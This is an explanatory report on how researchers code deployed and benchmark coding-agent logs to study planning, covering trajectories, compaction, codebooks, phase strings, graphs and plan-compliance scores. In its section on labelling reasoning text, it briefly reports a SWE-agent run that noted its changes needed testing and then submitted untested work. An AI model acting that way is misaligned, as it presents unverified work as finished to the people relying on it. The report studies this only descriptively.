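# Analysing the logs of deployed AI agents for planning and replanning

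## What an agent log records and what counts as a plan in it

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can use tools to search files, run commands or edit code. The software around the model records, in order, what the model wrote, which tools it called and what they returned. This record is the agent's log, which many researchers call a trajectory. Some researchers read logs to learn whether an agent plans, meaning that it decides on an order of work in advance, keeps to it, and changes it for a reason when something goes wrong. Most published measurements come from coding agents, whose software writes detailed logs by default.

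An agent log records actions and some text, but not intentions. The same orderly sequence of actions can come about in several ways.

### The cycle and its units

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, gives an example in which a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in the file auth.ts. The model first calls a tool that runs the tests, and the result lists three failures. It then reads the source file and the test file. It edits the source file and runs the tests again, and all three pass. Finally, it writes a message with no tool call, telling the user that the bug is gone, and the loop ends.

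*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software that runs the model, called the harness, sends it instructions, a list of tools and the conversation so far. The model replies with a tool call or a final message. If the reply is a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the conversation and queries the model again. The harness also controls how much of the earlier conversation the model receives.

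Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, give the cycle a formal shape. They define a trajectory as a sequence of triples,

T = [(t₁, a₁, r₁), (t₂, a₂, r₂), …, (tₙ, aₙ, rₙ)],

where t is the "thought" (the text before the action), a is the action and r is its result. One such triple is a step: a single tool call with the text before it and the result after it. A turn is everything the agent does between one user message and the next, and a session is all the turns of one continuous piece of work.

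Sources define "turn" and "step" differently, so their counts differ too. The repair of auth.ts takes five tool calls, which this report counts as five steps in one turn. Anthropic counts it as four turns, because its documentation defines a turn as one round trip between the model and the tools. Bolin uses "turn" as this report does. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) calls a turn a "request" and uses "step" for one call to the model together with all the tool calls it produces, which average 1.2 per step.

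Zhu and colleagues collected about 4,300 Claude Code and Codex sessions from 43 developers between September 2025 and June 2026. The median turn contained two tool calls, the mean was 10.8, and the longest one percent of turns had 113 or more. A turn with two tool calls leaves very little to plan, so questions about planning concern the minority of turns that are long.

### What a log holds and what it may lack

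According to Zhu and colleagues, the default logs of Claude Code and Codex both record the user's messages, the model's reasoning, the text shown to the user, the tool calls with their arguments, the results, and metadata such as the model's name. Every entry has a timestamp. Claude Code writes all this to a plain-text file on the user's machine, as Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains.

The reasoning would be the most useful entry for studying planning, but both programs encrypt it. Other collections also contain little reasoning. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, examined 5,851 sessions of real developers' work and found reasoning text in only 11.5 percent of them, with a median length of 40 characters, which suggests summaries of the reasoning. Research harnesses often record a thought before every action, but the thought is also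 generated text, and the action may not match it. Bouzenia and Pradel labelled 120 benchmark logs from three older agents by hand and found that such mismatches were rare but strongly correlated with failure or higher cost.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session approaches the limit, the harness replaces older messages with a summary, a process called compaction. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost, and Bolin reports that in Codex part of the replacement is an encrypted item that outsiders cannot read. Zhu and colleagues detected at least one compaction in 9.7 percent of sessions, and an average of 3.7 in the sessions that had any. The log file can therefore still contain an instruction that is no longer in the model's context, and an agent that seems to have decided to depart from its plan may have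 lost the plan through compaction.

The main log may also omit some of the work. An agent can hand a task to a subagent, a second run of a model with its own conversation. Only the subagent's final response returns to the parent, so an hour of searching and editing may appear as one step in the parent's log. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which collected real coding sessions, found at least one delegated task in 48 percent of those that used Claude Code. Some logging tools also save the subagents' transcripts, so an analyst has to check whether these exist.

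Finally, a harness records only what passes through it, so the log omits events such as a developer editing a file in another window. Anthropic says that Claude Code covers one such case by adding a note to the conversation when a file that the model has read changes on disk. If no note appears, the agent may look confused when it suddenly returns to a file it had already finished, even though it is responding sensibly to somebody else's edit.

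### Four things called a plan

An **instructed plan** is a set of steps that the user or the harness gives the agent to follow. SWE-agent, a research harness for repairing software, has one in its standing instructions: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) call such a plan "advisory". Nothing in the harness enforces it, and the model chooses each action based on whatever is in its context at that moment. Many software projects also keep files of standing instructions for agents. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) found that agents comply with these more often than not, with a sharp split between instructions they follow consistently and ones they essentially never follow.

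A **declared plan** consists of steps that the agent itself writes down. Codex has a built-in tool for this, and Claude Code has tools that create to-do items and mark them as in progress, completed or deleted. The agent may also declare its plan in prose or in a file that developers keep beside the code. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) found that such files most often contain implementation steps, the files concerned, and testing.

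Neither the presence nor the absence of a declared plan proves much by itself. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a harness that instructs the model to start any task of about three or more steps by writing a to-do list, and reminds it if it has not done so. A list in that log mainly shows that the model followed the harness's instructions. Claude Code now offers its to-do tools by default only on Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models. Newer models handle multi-step work without a written list, according to Anthropic's *Todo tracking*, so their logs may contain no list even when the agent organised its work well.

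One session can contain two declared plans that differ. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the to-do list with the prose plans in 535 sessions that had both, using F1, a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1. The average was 0.275. Their explanation is that the plans cover different horizons, since the agent typically writes the list early, in the terms of the user's request, and writes the prose later, after reading the code, to cover the next few steps.

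The **order visible in the actions** is the sequence of labels an analyst gets after marking each step with the kind of work it does. Every log has such an order, whether or not anything guided it.

A **learned routine** is a sequence of steps that the model acquired in training. It leaves no text in the log, so researchers can only infer it, for example when SWE-agent still follows much of the usual repair sequence after they delete the plan from its instructions.

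An agent's logged actions can differ from the plan it was given. Liu and colleagues changed SWE-agent's instructions so that patching came before reproducing the bug. Devstral-small, a small model specialised in coding, still reproduced the bug first, as it mostly does when given no plan. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, appeared to follow the same instructions more closely, often going straight from reading code to patching it. But it also tends to do this without a plan, so the match is weak evidence that the instruction had any effect. Liu and colleagues read the Devstral result as a sign that agents put workable procedures ahead of prescribed ones. That may be right, though a fixed habit would have produced the same log.

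### Why success does not reveal planning

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* that solving a problem does not show that the agent's plan worked, because the agent can also reach the goal through memorisation, chance or an inefficient detour. Memorisation is a particular concern with public benchmarks, because the problems and their solutions may have been in the model's training data.

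In one condition of their experiments, a model wrote a plan and then received it as context while it worked step by step, but nothing forced it to follow the plan. On ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, 48 percent of these runs succeeded. A rule-based check found that each of the three models tested (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B) carried out its declared steps in order in at most 27 percent of runs. Even if all the runs that followed their plan succeeded, about a fifth of all runs must have succeeded without following it. The exact share is uncertain because the check may have missed some matching steps.

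Failure is no better a guide because, as Oota and colleagues note, an agent can follow a plan faithfully and still fail if the plan did not suit the task.

Suppose, then, that a log is orderly and the task succeeded, as in the repair of auth.ts. There are at least three explanations:

- **The agent followed a plan.** Before the first tool call, something fixed the sequence of testing, reading, editing and testing again, and the later steps carried it out.
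- **It reacted step by step.** The failed tests pointed to a file, the file contained a visible mistake, and the edit called for a new test. Each result was enough to prompt the next action, and no sequence existed beforehand.
- **It repeated a learned routine.** The model's training contained many repairs in this order, and it would have produced much the same order for almost any bug.

The second explanation deserves more weight than it usually gets, because it is close to how the developers describe their product. Anthropic writes that Claude uses what it learned in each step to determine what the next one requires. There is also an older argument for it by Lucy Suchman, whom Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite. She held four decades ago that people use plans as resources while acting, that plans do not control the action, and that much of what looks like plan-following is reconstructed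 afterwards. An analyst who turns a log into a neat list of phases may be making the same kind of reconstruction.

The explanations can also be true together, as when a routine supplies the outline and reactions fill in the detail. An undisturbed run like the repair of auth.ts fits all three, so researchers need a disturbance to separate them. After an unexpected error, an agent with a plan should return to the remaining items or revise them, while a purely reactive agent has none to return to. An agent following a routine should keep to its usual order even where the instructions call for a different one.

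### Benchmark logs and deployed logs

Benchmarks make such comparisons easier. In SWE-bench, a widely used set of real software problems, the agent receives a full description of one issue, works alone until it submits a patch, and then faces a fixed set of tests. Researchers can rerun the same task with another model or another plan. But benchmarks give a narrow picture of the work. Zhu and colleagues observe that a benchmark task is like just one of the many requests in a real project, and that some benchmarks allow only a command line, while everyday agents have a range of tools.

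A deployed log records work that a real user gave the agent, so it contains the user's actions as well as the agent's. Baumann and colleagues report that users in SWE-chat interrupted the agent in 4.5 percent of turns and pushed back against its output in another 45.7 percent, by correcting it, rejecting it or reporting that something did not work. The second figure is less certain because a language model assigned the pushback labels. The same kind of labelling found that users changed the goal partway through in 4.6 percent of the sessions in which the agent wrote practically all the committed code, and in 8.0 percent of the others.

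In a benchmark log, a change of direction has to come from the agent or from a tool result. In a deployed log, the simpler explanation is often that the user asked for it. Claude Code lets users type a correction while the agent is still working. The model receives it as soon as the running tool calls finish, and the harness treats it as part of the same turn. An analyst who looks for user messages only at the start of a turn will miss the correction and may credit the agent with a change of plan that the user ordered.

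## Coding actions by plan step

Researchers can see the order in an agent's actions only after they have classified each action by the kind of work it was. They call this coding, a term from the social sciences for labelling records according to written rules. They bring the logs into one format, choose the unit to label, write the rules (the codebook), label every unit, merge neighbouring units with the same label, and study the resulting sequence. Each choice affects the result, so two research groups can get different sequences from the same log.

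### Parsing the log and choosing the unit

Each harness has its own log format, so Bouzenia and Pradel needed a separate parser for each of their three agents. RepairAgent and OpenHands recorded the thought, action and result separately, though in different file structures. AutoCodeRover produced less structured text, so its parser searched for the names of known tools, took the reasoning before each one as the thought, and stored the output as the result.

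The next choice is which unit to label. A single tool call can do several things, such as a shell command that changes directory, installs a package and runs a test. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) splits such commands into their parts and labels each part. Some of the same researchers later wrote *From Plan to Action*, the study of instructed plans described in the previous section.

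*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* labels whole "turns" by their main purpose on SWE-bench, but labels every tool call separately on Terminal-Bench, where the agent works through shell commands. A SWE-bench turn must mean one exchange between the model and its tools, because each run has only one user message. Labelling whole turns gives a shorter, more readable sequence but loses secondary actions. If an agent installs a missing package and reruns a test in the same turn, the label can record only one of those actions.

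### The codebook

Bouzenia and Pradel based their codebook on what developers do when they debug. It has eight categories: explore, locate, search, reproduce, generate fix, run tests, refactor and explain. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) uses 13 symbols, several of which also record how the action ended. For example, an edit followed by a syntax error has a different symbol from a clean edit.

The main difficulty in writing a codebook is that one tool can serve several purposes. In the 2025 study, two authors and GPT-5 independently assigned phases to the agents' actions, where a phase is a kind of work such as finding the bug or repairing it. The two authors then settled the disagreements. All three annotators noted that some tools fit more than one phase. The command `cat` normally prints a file, but it writes one when its output is redirected to a file. Running a test can help to find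 a bug or to check a repair. *AgentLens* (2026) gives the example of reading a test file, which may be exploration before the first patch and verification after it.

Both codebooks resolve this by looking at what the agent has already done. *From Plan to Action* does the same, with phases taken from the plan that SWE-agent gives to the model. The rules of Liu and colleagues are:

- Navigation (N): the agent inspects files or directories.
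- Reproduction (R): the agent writes or runs a new test before it has edited any application code.
- Patch (P): the agent edits application code.
- Validation (V): the agent writes or runs a new test after a patch.

Actions outside these four phases, such as checking which packages are installed, get the label General. Running tests that were already in the repository also falls outside the phases, because Liu and colleagues treat it as regression testing, which the standard plan does not mention. When the agent writes Python directly into a command, their program parses the code and looks for signs of a test, such as assertions or an imported testing library.

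One of the paper's examples is a successful run of SWE-agent with the model DeepSeek-R1. The agent opened the faulty file, wrote a test, ran it and edited the file. It spent the next three steps writing and running a more comprehensive test, then edited the file again to handle corner cases and reran the test. The nine steps are labelled, in order, N R R P V V V P V.

Even identical commands can get different labels at different points in a run. *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) shows a run in which SWE-agent wrote a script to reproduce a bug, ran it, patched the code and ran the same script again. The first execution counts as localization, the paper's term for finding the source of the bug, and the second as validation.

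This rule is a reasonable but mechanical guess about purpose. If an agent's first edit misses the bug, the agent may run a test to keep looking for the cause, but the rule will still label that test Validation.

The 2025 codebook has only three phases: Localization (L), Patching (P) and Validation (V). It includes reproducing the bug in Localization and does not distinguish the repository's existing tests from other tests. An agent that patches the code and then runs only the existing tests has therefore performed Validation under the 2025 rules but skipped it under the 2026 rules.

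### An illustration in 14 steps

In the following invented log, a user asks an agent to fix a bug in a program that reads dates. Before its first tool call, the agent declares a five-item plan: find the parser, write a failing test, fix the bug, run the tests, and update the changelog. Whenever the agent runs a test, it runs the one it wrote at step 3.

| Step | Action and result | Label |
|---|---|---|
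| 1 | Searches for the parser | N |
| 2 | Opens dates.py | N |
| 3 | Writes a test | R |
| 4 | Runs the test: missing-package error | R |
| 5 | Runs the test: same error | R |
| 6 | Runs the test: same error | R |
| 7 | Opens timezone.py | N |
| 8 | Edits dates.py | P |
| 9 | Runs the test: same error | V |
| 10 | Installs the package | General |
| 11 | Runs the test: it fails | V |
| 12 | Edits dates.py | P |
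| 13 | Runs the test: it passes | V |
| 14 | Submits the work | uncoded |

Repeated errors like this one do happen. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a SWE-bench run in which Claude Code, with Sonnet 4.6 as its main model, executed one test eight times without changing its patch and got the same module error every time.

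The labels in the table follow the 2026 rules, but several are doubtful. Steps 4 to 6 count as Reproduction because the agent ran a new test before it had edited the code. But the missing package stopped the test each time, so the agent never saw the bug. Liu and colleagues label an action by the phase it attempts, so four R's in a row show only that the agent tried to reproduce the bug.

Step 9 gets the label V because the agent edited dates.py after step 6, but it runs the same command as step 6 and hits the same error, so it validates nothing. A codebook that records outcomes handles this better. *Beyond Resolution Rates* has separate symbols for test runs that pass, fail or stop with a runtime error, so steps 9, 11 and 13 would probably each get a different symbol.

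Step 11 is doubtful for another reason. It counts as Validation because it comes after an edit, but it is also the first step where the test actually runs and the agent has the failing test it planned to write. Nobody can tell from the log whether the test would have failed on the original code.

Step 7 gets an N because the agent opened a file, regardless of why it did so. If it suspected that the bug was in timezone.py, it was continuing the plan's first item. If it was looking for the import that caused the error, it was responding to the error. It may also have been opening files aimlessly, which would have nothing to do with the plan.

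Installing the package at step 10 is coded as General, although it finally removed the obstacle. *Beyond Resolution Rates* would give it a symbol for environment setup. In an OpenHands log, it could count as part of the instructed plan, because OpenHands tells its agent to install and run the tests.

No step in the log corresponds to the last item of the declared plan, the changelog. Changelog edits also have no letter of their own. Under the 2025 rules, such an edit would count as Patching, as does any edit to a file that is not a test. Under the 2026 rules it would presumably be General, since a changelog is not application code. An analyst therefore can't tell from the sequence of phases that the agent forgot the changelog, and has to check the agent's own list.

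### Rules, people and LLM judges

A program that applies fixed rules is fast and gives the same labels every time. The analyses in the 2025 study covered 4,000 logs and finished within four minutes. Anyone who disagrees with a label can find the rule that produced it. A harness with different tools needs a new list of which tool belongs to which phase, but writing one takes only modest work. A more serious limit is that the rules use only the command, the file and the earlier actions, which are not enough to determine the label for step 7 of the illustration.

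A person can also read what the agent wrote before the step and what it did with the result. Bouzenia and Pradel used a program to label the tools whose purpose was clear and inspected the remaining actions by hand. One author did the first labelling, and several discussed the doubtful cases. They left 8.3 percent of the actions out of their later analyses because these fitted none of the eight categories. Among them were internal state changes in RepairAgent and malformed commands in AutoCodeRover. Labelling by hand is slow, which is why they studied 120 logs and not thousands. Unlike a rule, a person who knows how a run ended may also let that knowledge affect how they label an early step.

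An LLM judge is a language model that labels logs according to a codebook. It can read the text as a person does and process far more of it, but its labels depend on which model is used. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) therefore separates two layers of labels. Fixed rules label actions, their observable effects and their phases, and the main analyses use only these labels. A language model adds finer tags for the few detectors that need them, with a warning that the tags may change. Hu and colleagues labelled 1,200 logs using rules with help from a language model.

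Rules seem the best choice for coding actions into broad phases, because most of the evidence is in the command itself. Judging whether a step served a particular plan item depends on meaning, so a person or a model has to read the step. The section on reliability covers how well such readers agree.

### From labels to a string

The next operation merges neighbouring steps with the same label. Liu, Chen and colleagues call the result a Langutory, a string of phase letters in which subscripts give the number of steps merged. They compare two SWE-agent runs on the same issue in Django, a framework for building websites. The run with Devstral-small became L₅P₅LPV, and the run with DeepSeek-V3 became L₆P. SWE-agent fixed the issue in both runs, but with DeepSeek-V3 it never tested its patch.

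The illustration becomes N₂R₄NPV₂PV if the analyst drops the General label, and N₂R₄NPV General VPV if they keep it. The first version is tidier, but it joins steps 9 and 11 into one stretch of validation and leaves out the installation between them, which explains why the test behaved differently the second time. The 2025 codebook produces an even shorter string, L₇PV₂PV, in which the trouble with the missing package before the first edit looks like a long search for the bug.

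Removing the subscripts as well leaves the phase transition sequence, which is N R N P V P V in the illustration. Liu and colleagues use these sequences to find shortcuts, where an agent skips a phase, and backtracks, where it returns to an earlier one. They can also use the sequences to check whether the phases follow the order of the instructed plan. The next section discusses this check.

Their 4,000 runs came from two harnesses, SWE-agent and OpenHands, each used with DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Devstral-small and Claude Sonnet 4. The tasks all came from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked selection of 500 SWE-bench problems. The transition sequences averaged 8.39 phases, and the longest had 188. Runs that solved the problem almost always ended in Validation, while unsuccessful ones often stopped during Localization or Patching.

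The study also looked for the longest pattern shared by at least 30 percent of the runs in a group. On easy problems, successful runs typically shared a short sequence of Localization, Patching and Validation, and the patterns were longer on harder problems. Unsuccessful runs alternated more between Patching and Validation. The study describes the successful runs as structured and the unsuccessful ones as repetitive or disordered.

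That description fits many of the groups but not all. For SWE-agent with DeepSeek-R1, the shared pattern on easy problems was L P V in both successful and unsuccessful runs. For OpenHands with DeepSeek-V3, it was L₂PV in both on problems of medium difficulty. An orderly string evidently does not guarantee a good repair, because it does not show whether the agent found the right place in the code or wrote a sensible test.

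### From labels to a graph

A string makes runs easy to compare, but it does not show when an agent returns to exactly the same file or command. For this purpose Liu, Chen and colleagues turn the log into a graph, which they call a Graphectory. It has the form

G = (V, TE ⊎ SE),

where V is the set of nodes, TE the set of temporal edges and SE the set of structural edges. (The V in this formula has nothing to do with Validation.) Each node is one distinct action, identified by its type and its arguments. It stores the action's phase, every step at which the agent took it, and what happened each time. A temporal edge connects an action to the one that followed it. A structural edge connects a larger part of the project to a smaller part inside it, for instance a directory to one of its files.

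In the illustration, the agent runs the test command at steps 4, 5, 6, 9, 11 and 13. In the graph these six steps form a single node, which belongs to both Reproduction and Validation. If the two edits to dates.py had different contents, the graph has nine nodes for the 14 steps, connected by 13 temporal edges. Two of these edges lead from the test node back to itself, one from step 4 to step 5 and one from step 5 to step 6. Other edges form longer loops, in which the agent opens a file, edits the code or installs the package before running the test again. The graph makes the repetition obvious, but it doesn't show whether a repeat was pointless, and those at steps 11 and 13 clearly were not.

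The structural edges help show whether an agent narrowed its search steadily. In the Django example, the DeepSeek-V3 agent entered the wrong directory, went back up to the parent, and then entered the neighbouring directory where the faulty file was. The phase string records all of this as a run of L's, so it doesn't show the backtracking.

Graphs also make long logs manageable. Jyu and colleagues report that the raw logs from this collection average 35,664 lines, while the graphs average about 35 nodes and 50 edges. They asked five people to find logs with certain features, such as a command repeated at least 20 times. The participants got 2 of 25 answers right with SWE-agent's text viewer and 21 of 25 with the graph viewer. The comparison somewhat overstates the graph viewer's advantage, because everybody used it second and the tasks suited visual search, as Jyu and colleagues acknowledge.

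### What separated success from failure

For each agent, Bouzenia and Pradel drew 40 logs at random, about ten of them from successful runs. The logs contain 2,822 steps in total, which the two researchers call iterations. One of the agents, RepairAgent, still ran on GPT-3.5.

Across the three agents, the most common actions were generating a fix (23 percent), running tests (20 percent), explaining (20 percent) and exploring (18 percent). To find typical sequences, the researchers moved a window of four actions along each log and counted the combinations. They also tried windows of five and six, but four gave the richest set of recurring patterns. In the illustration, the window over steps 3 to 6 would contain one Reproduce action followed by three Run tests actions.

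Logs of successful runs tended to mix different kinds of work. When RepairAgent succeeded, it alternated between attempting fixes and exploring or explaining, and no single sequence dominated. When it failed, it had often attempted several fixes in a row. OpenHands failed more often when it kept exploring and searching, or kept testing and fixing, without doing anything else in between.

In the second part of the study, the researchers examined how each piece of a log relates to the next. They labelled about 14,000 pairs by hand, of five kinds: a thought and the action in the same step, two consecutive thoughts, two consecutive actions, a result and the following thought, and a result and the following action. They developed the list of labels as they read, a method called open coding. For example, a pair of actions can be labelled a follow-up, a refinement, a repetition or a divergence.

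Repetition was more common in failed runs. In RepairAgent's logs, repetitions made up 11.3 percent of action pairs in failed runs and 5.3 percent in successful ones. For AutoCodeRover, the figures were 7.3 percent and zero. In RepairAgent's failed runs, 6.5 percent of results had little or no influence on the next action, compared with 0.9 percent in successful runs. Divergence, where an action does not follow naturally from the previous one, was more common in RepairAgent's successful runs (26.1 percent, compared with 16.7 percent in failed ones). The authors attribute this to shifts between phases, such as from searching to proposing a fix, so an abrupt change is not necessarily a lapse in planning.

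Mismatches between thought and action are rare, but they can waste many steps. In one run, RepairAgent had found a plausible fix for a bug at its fifth step. Its thought was to refine that fix, but its action submitted an empty one. The run continued to step 38, although the correct patch was already available at step 6.

Such a case is instructive, but the general pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. Each agent had only about ten successes, so a few unusual runs can change the percentages. RepairAgent's failed runs also averaged 40 steps, against 22 for its successful ones, because the agent continues until it finds a fix or reaches its limit. An agent that is stuck on a hard problem has more steps in which to repeat itself, so repetition may be a result of failing as well as a cause. Bouzenia and Pradel claim only that repetition is associated with failure.

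Another limitation for studying planning is that all five relations connect parts of the same step or of neighbouring steps. A plan usually matters over longer distances, as when an agent remembers at step 13 that, before step 1, it promised to write a changelog entry. The researchers left out such distant connections because they are hard to label consistently.

### Labelling the text as well

Phase labels describe what the agent did to the code. To label deliberation as well, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a taxonomy called Act·ONOMY in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*. It divides 10 actions into 46 sub-actions, and those into 120 fine categories. One of the 10 actions is planning, which covers breaking a task into parts, drawing up a workflow, choosing a strategy and modifying a plan. Others include reasoning, evaluating, executing and reflecting.

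The codebook began with categories from an existing theory of how language agents are built. The authors then compared these with 565 sentences from 20 research papers that describe what agents do. A language model suggested a label for each sentence, and six authors reviewed the suggestions. The authors acknowledge that such papers may emphasise what an agent is designed to do and omit behaviour that only its logs reveal. For example, a paper is more likely to mention that its agent reflects on its mistakes than that it runs the same broken test three times.

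A language model first picks out passages in the log's thoughts and actions that indicate some behaviour. It labels each passage at all three levels and keeps the quotation as evidence. If a passage is unclear, the model can look up ambiguous cases that people have already decided. The software then counts the labels and summarises the run.

In the last step of an unsuccessful SWE-agent run, for example, the agent concluded that its changes were in place, said it would be prudent to test them, noted that it could not run a Django server, and submitted its work anyway. Phase coding would record only the submission, which has no letter. Act·ONOMY gives the step four labels, which together show that the agent recognised the need for a test before skipping it.

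Gao and colleagues then asked whether this was typical. They applied 2,289 labels to 32 public SWE-agent logs, 16 from solved and 16 from unsolved tasks. The agent admitted a limit and submitted anyway in four of the unsolved tasks and one of the solved ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the last three steps, reflecting made up 9.5 percent of the labels in unsolved tasks and 2.8 percent in solved ones. The 95 percent confidence interval for that difference runs from 1.2 to 12.2 percentage points. Over whole logs, the agent reflected about equally often in the two groups (9.1 and 9.8 percent).

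The late reflection may be a real sign of trouble, but the paper describes the comparison as exploratory, and it needs a larger sample. The comparison also doesn't show that reflecting harms an agent, because an agent whose repair is going badly has more to reflect on just before it stops.

Act·ONOMY also needs text, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that most sessions of real developers' work contain no reasoning text. Without it, analysts can't apply most of the labels for planning and reflecting, and have only the tool calls and the phases they can infer from them.

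## Comparing the actions with a stated plan

Researchers check whether a phase sequence matches a plan by writing the plan in the same letters and comparing the two. The plan in SWE-agent's instructions becomes N R P V (navigation, reproduction, patch, validation). Plans that agents declare themselves are harder to translate into letters because the wording differs from run to run, so researchers usually match each declared step to individual actions.

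### Scoring a log against a plan

Liu and colleagues define "plan compliance" as how closely the agent's actions match the plan, and calculate it from three measures. In the formulas below, Φ is the set of phases in the plan, m is the number of those phases, and L is the set of phases that occur in the log.

- Phase compliance is the share of the plan's phases that occur at least once: PPC = |Φ ∩ L| / |Φ|.
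- Order compliance is the share of the plan's phases that first occur in the planned order: POC = LIS(i₁, …, iₘ) / m. Here iₖ is the position at which the plan's kth phase first occurs, and LIS is the length of the longest increasing subsequence of these positions.
- Phase fidelity falls below 1 when the log contains phases that are not in the plan: PPF = |Φ| / |Φ ∪ L|.

The overall score is their geometric mean, PC = (PPC · POC · PPF)^(1/3), which is 1 for perfect compliance.

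In one of the paper's examples, a run that did not fix its issue, the agent spent four steps writing and running tests before it looked at the code. N, R, P and V first occurred at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing subsequence is 1, 8, 10, so order compliance is 3/4. If the other two measures are 1, the overall score is 0.91. In another example, which also did not fix its issue, the agent read some code, patched it and submitted without running any test. Phase compliance and order compliance are both 0.5, and the overall score is 0.63.

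Skipping a phase lowers the score more than misplacing one, because a phase that never occurs can't be in the right order either, so two of the measures fall. Skipping one phase out of four gives a score of 0.83, while misplacing one gives 0.91.

In the illustration, the agent first navigates at step 1, reproduces at step 3, patches at step 8 and validates at step 9. All four phases are present and in order, so phase compliance and order compliance are both 1. The formulas use only the first occurrence of each phase, so the repeated package error doesn't lower either score, and an agent that fixed the bug in four steps without errors would get the same scores.

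Fidelity depends on how the analyst treats General steps, such as installing the package at step 10. The program that Liu and colleagues published in 2025 drops these steps before it builds the phase string. The 2026 study apparently does the same. DeepSeek-V3's average fidelity there is 0.99, which would be impossible if General steps counted as an extra phase, because every completed run includes the General step of submitting the work. The illustration therefore scores a perfect 1, but would score 0.93 if General counted as a phase.

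However, the four-phase plan is SWE-agent's, and the agent in the illustration declared five items. If the changelog it forgot is counted as a fifth phase, only four of the five phases occur. Phase compliance and order compliance then both drop to 0.8 while fidelity stays at 1, which lowers the overall score to about 0.86.

### Four models and the standard plan

Liu and colleagues analysed 21,120 SWE-agent runs with four models, all from 2025 or earlier: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. Most of the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, and 31 came from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose problems are less likely to have been in the models' training data.

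The researchers used eight plan settings. One was SWE-agent's standard plan, and another had no plan. One setting removed the reproduction phase, and another removed validation. Two others added either running the repository's existing tests or summarising the changes before submission. Of the last two, one moved patching ahead of reproduction, and the other repeated the standard plan every five steps.

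The table shows average scores under the standard plan on SWE-bench Verified. In each pair, the first number is for runs that solved the issue and the second is for runs that did not.

| Model | Issues solved | Phase compliance | Order compliance | Phase fidelity | Overall | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 64.8% | 0.99 / 0.95 | 0.99 / 0.95 | 0.80 / 0.81 | 0.92 / 0.90 | 0.00001 |
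| GPT-5 mini | 56.3% | 0.72 / 0.76 | 0.72 / 0.76 | 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.285 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.4% | 0.73 / 0.68 | 0.69 / 0.63 | 0.86 / 0.87 | 0.76 / 0.72 | 0.032 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.4% | 0.79 / 0.77 | 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.83 / 0.81 | 0.60 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if solved and unsolved runs did not really differ in compliance.

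Devstral-small went through nearly all the phases in the right order. It lost points almost entirely on fidelity, because it also ran the repository's existing tests. One extra phase on top of four gives a fidelity of 4/5, so even an agent that followed every instruction would score only 0.93 if it also ran those tests. Liu and colleagues consider the tests useful and conclude that the standard plan is incomplete.

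GPT-5 mini also ran existing tests, and it usually skipped reproduction. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 often left phases out or changed their order. DeepSeek-R1 also added phases of its own, while DeepSeek-V3 rarely did anything outside the plan.

These results are too weak to support the study's claim that following the plan helps all four agents. Solved runs complied significantly more than unsolved ones for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, but the differences are only 0.02 and 0.04. DeepSeek-V3 shows no clear difference, and GPT-5 mini complied less in solved runs. Even a real difference could have another cause, since an agent that gets stuck may stop before it reaches validation. Comparing the models doesn't support the claim either, because GPT-5 mini complied less than DeepSeek-V3 but solved far more issues.

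Chance also strongly affects whether a run succeeds. Liu and colleagues ran the standard plan three times and, for each model, kept only the issues it solved every time or never. That left 401 of the 500 issues for GPT-5 mini, 323 for DeepSeek-V3, 308 for Devstral-small and 287 for DeepSeek-R1. Compliance on these issues was almost the same as on the full benchmark, so compliance scores seem more reliable than the success rate of any single run.

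### Taking the plan away

Liu and colleagues tested how closely the agents would match the plan without being given it. They deleted the plan and told the agents only to change the code to meet the requirements in the issue.

Devstral-small still started with navigation, and most of its runs went through the sequence N R P V, with some other phases in between. GPT-5 mini also kept much of the sequence but often skipped reproduction. The two DeepSeek models mostly just navigated and patched.

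This is the study's clearest evidence of learned routines. Some of the order would appear in any case, because an agent has to find code before editing it. But an agent doesn't have to write a test that reproduces the bug before starting on a fix, and the DeepSeek models usually didn't. Devstral-small wrote the test first without being told to, so the habit probably comes from its training.

The experiment also affects how to interpret the compliance scores. A run with only navigation and patching has a phase compliance of 0.5. With the standard plan, the DeepSeek models averaged between 0.68 and 0.79, so the instructions probably led them to reproduce bugs or validate patches more often. Devstral-small scored much higher, but it would have done most of the same things without the plan. The plan may therefore have affected the most compliant model less than the less compliant ones. An analyst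 with only deployment logs cannot make this comparison, because the logs don't include a second run of the same request without the plan.

All four models solved fewer issues without the plan. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini but substantial for DeepSeek-R1, even though DeepSeek-R1 had followed the plan poorly. Liu and colleagues think the plan keeps an agent's reasoning focused even when the agent does not follow it closely. Without the plan, the DeepSeek models tended to settle on a patch too early.

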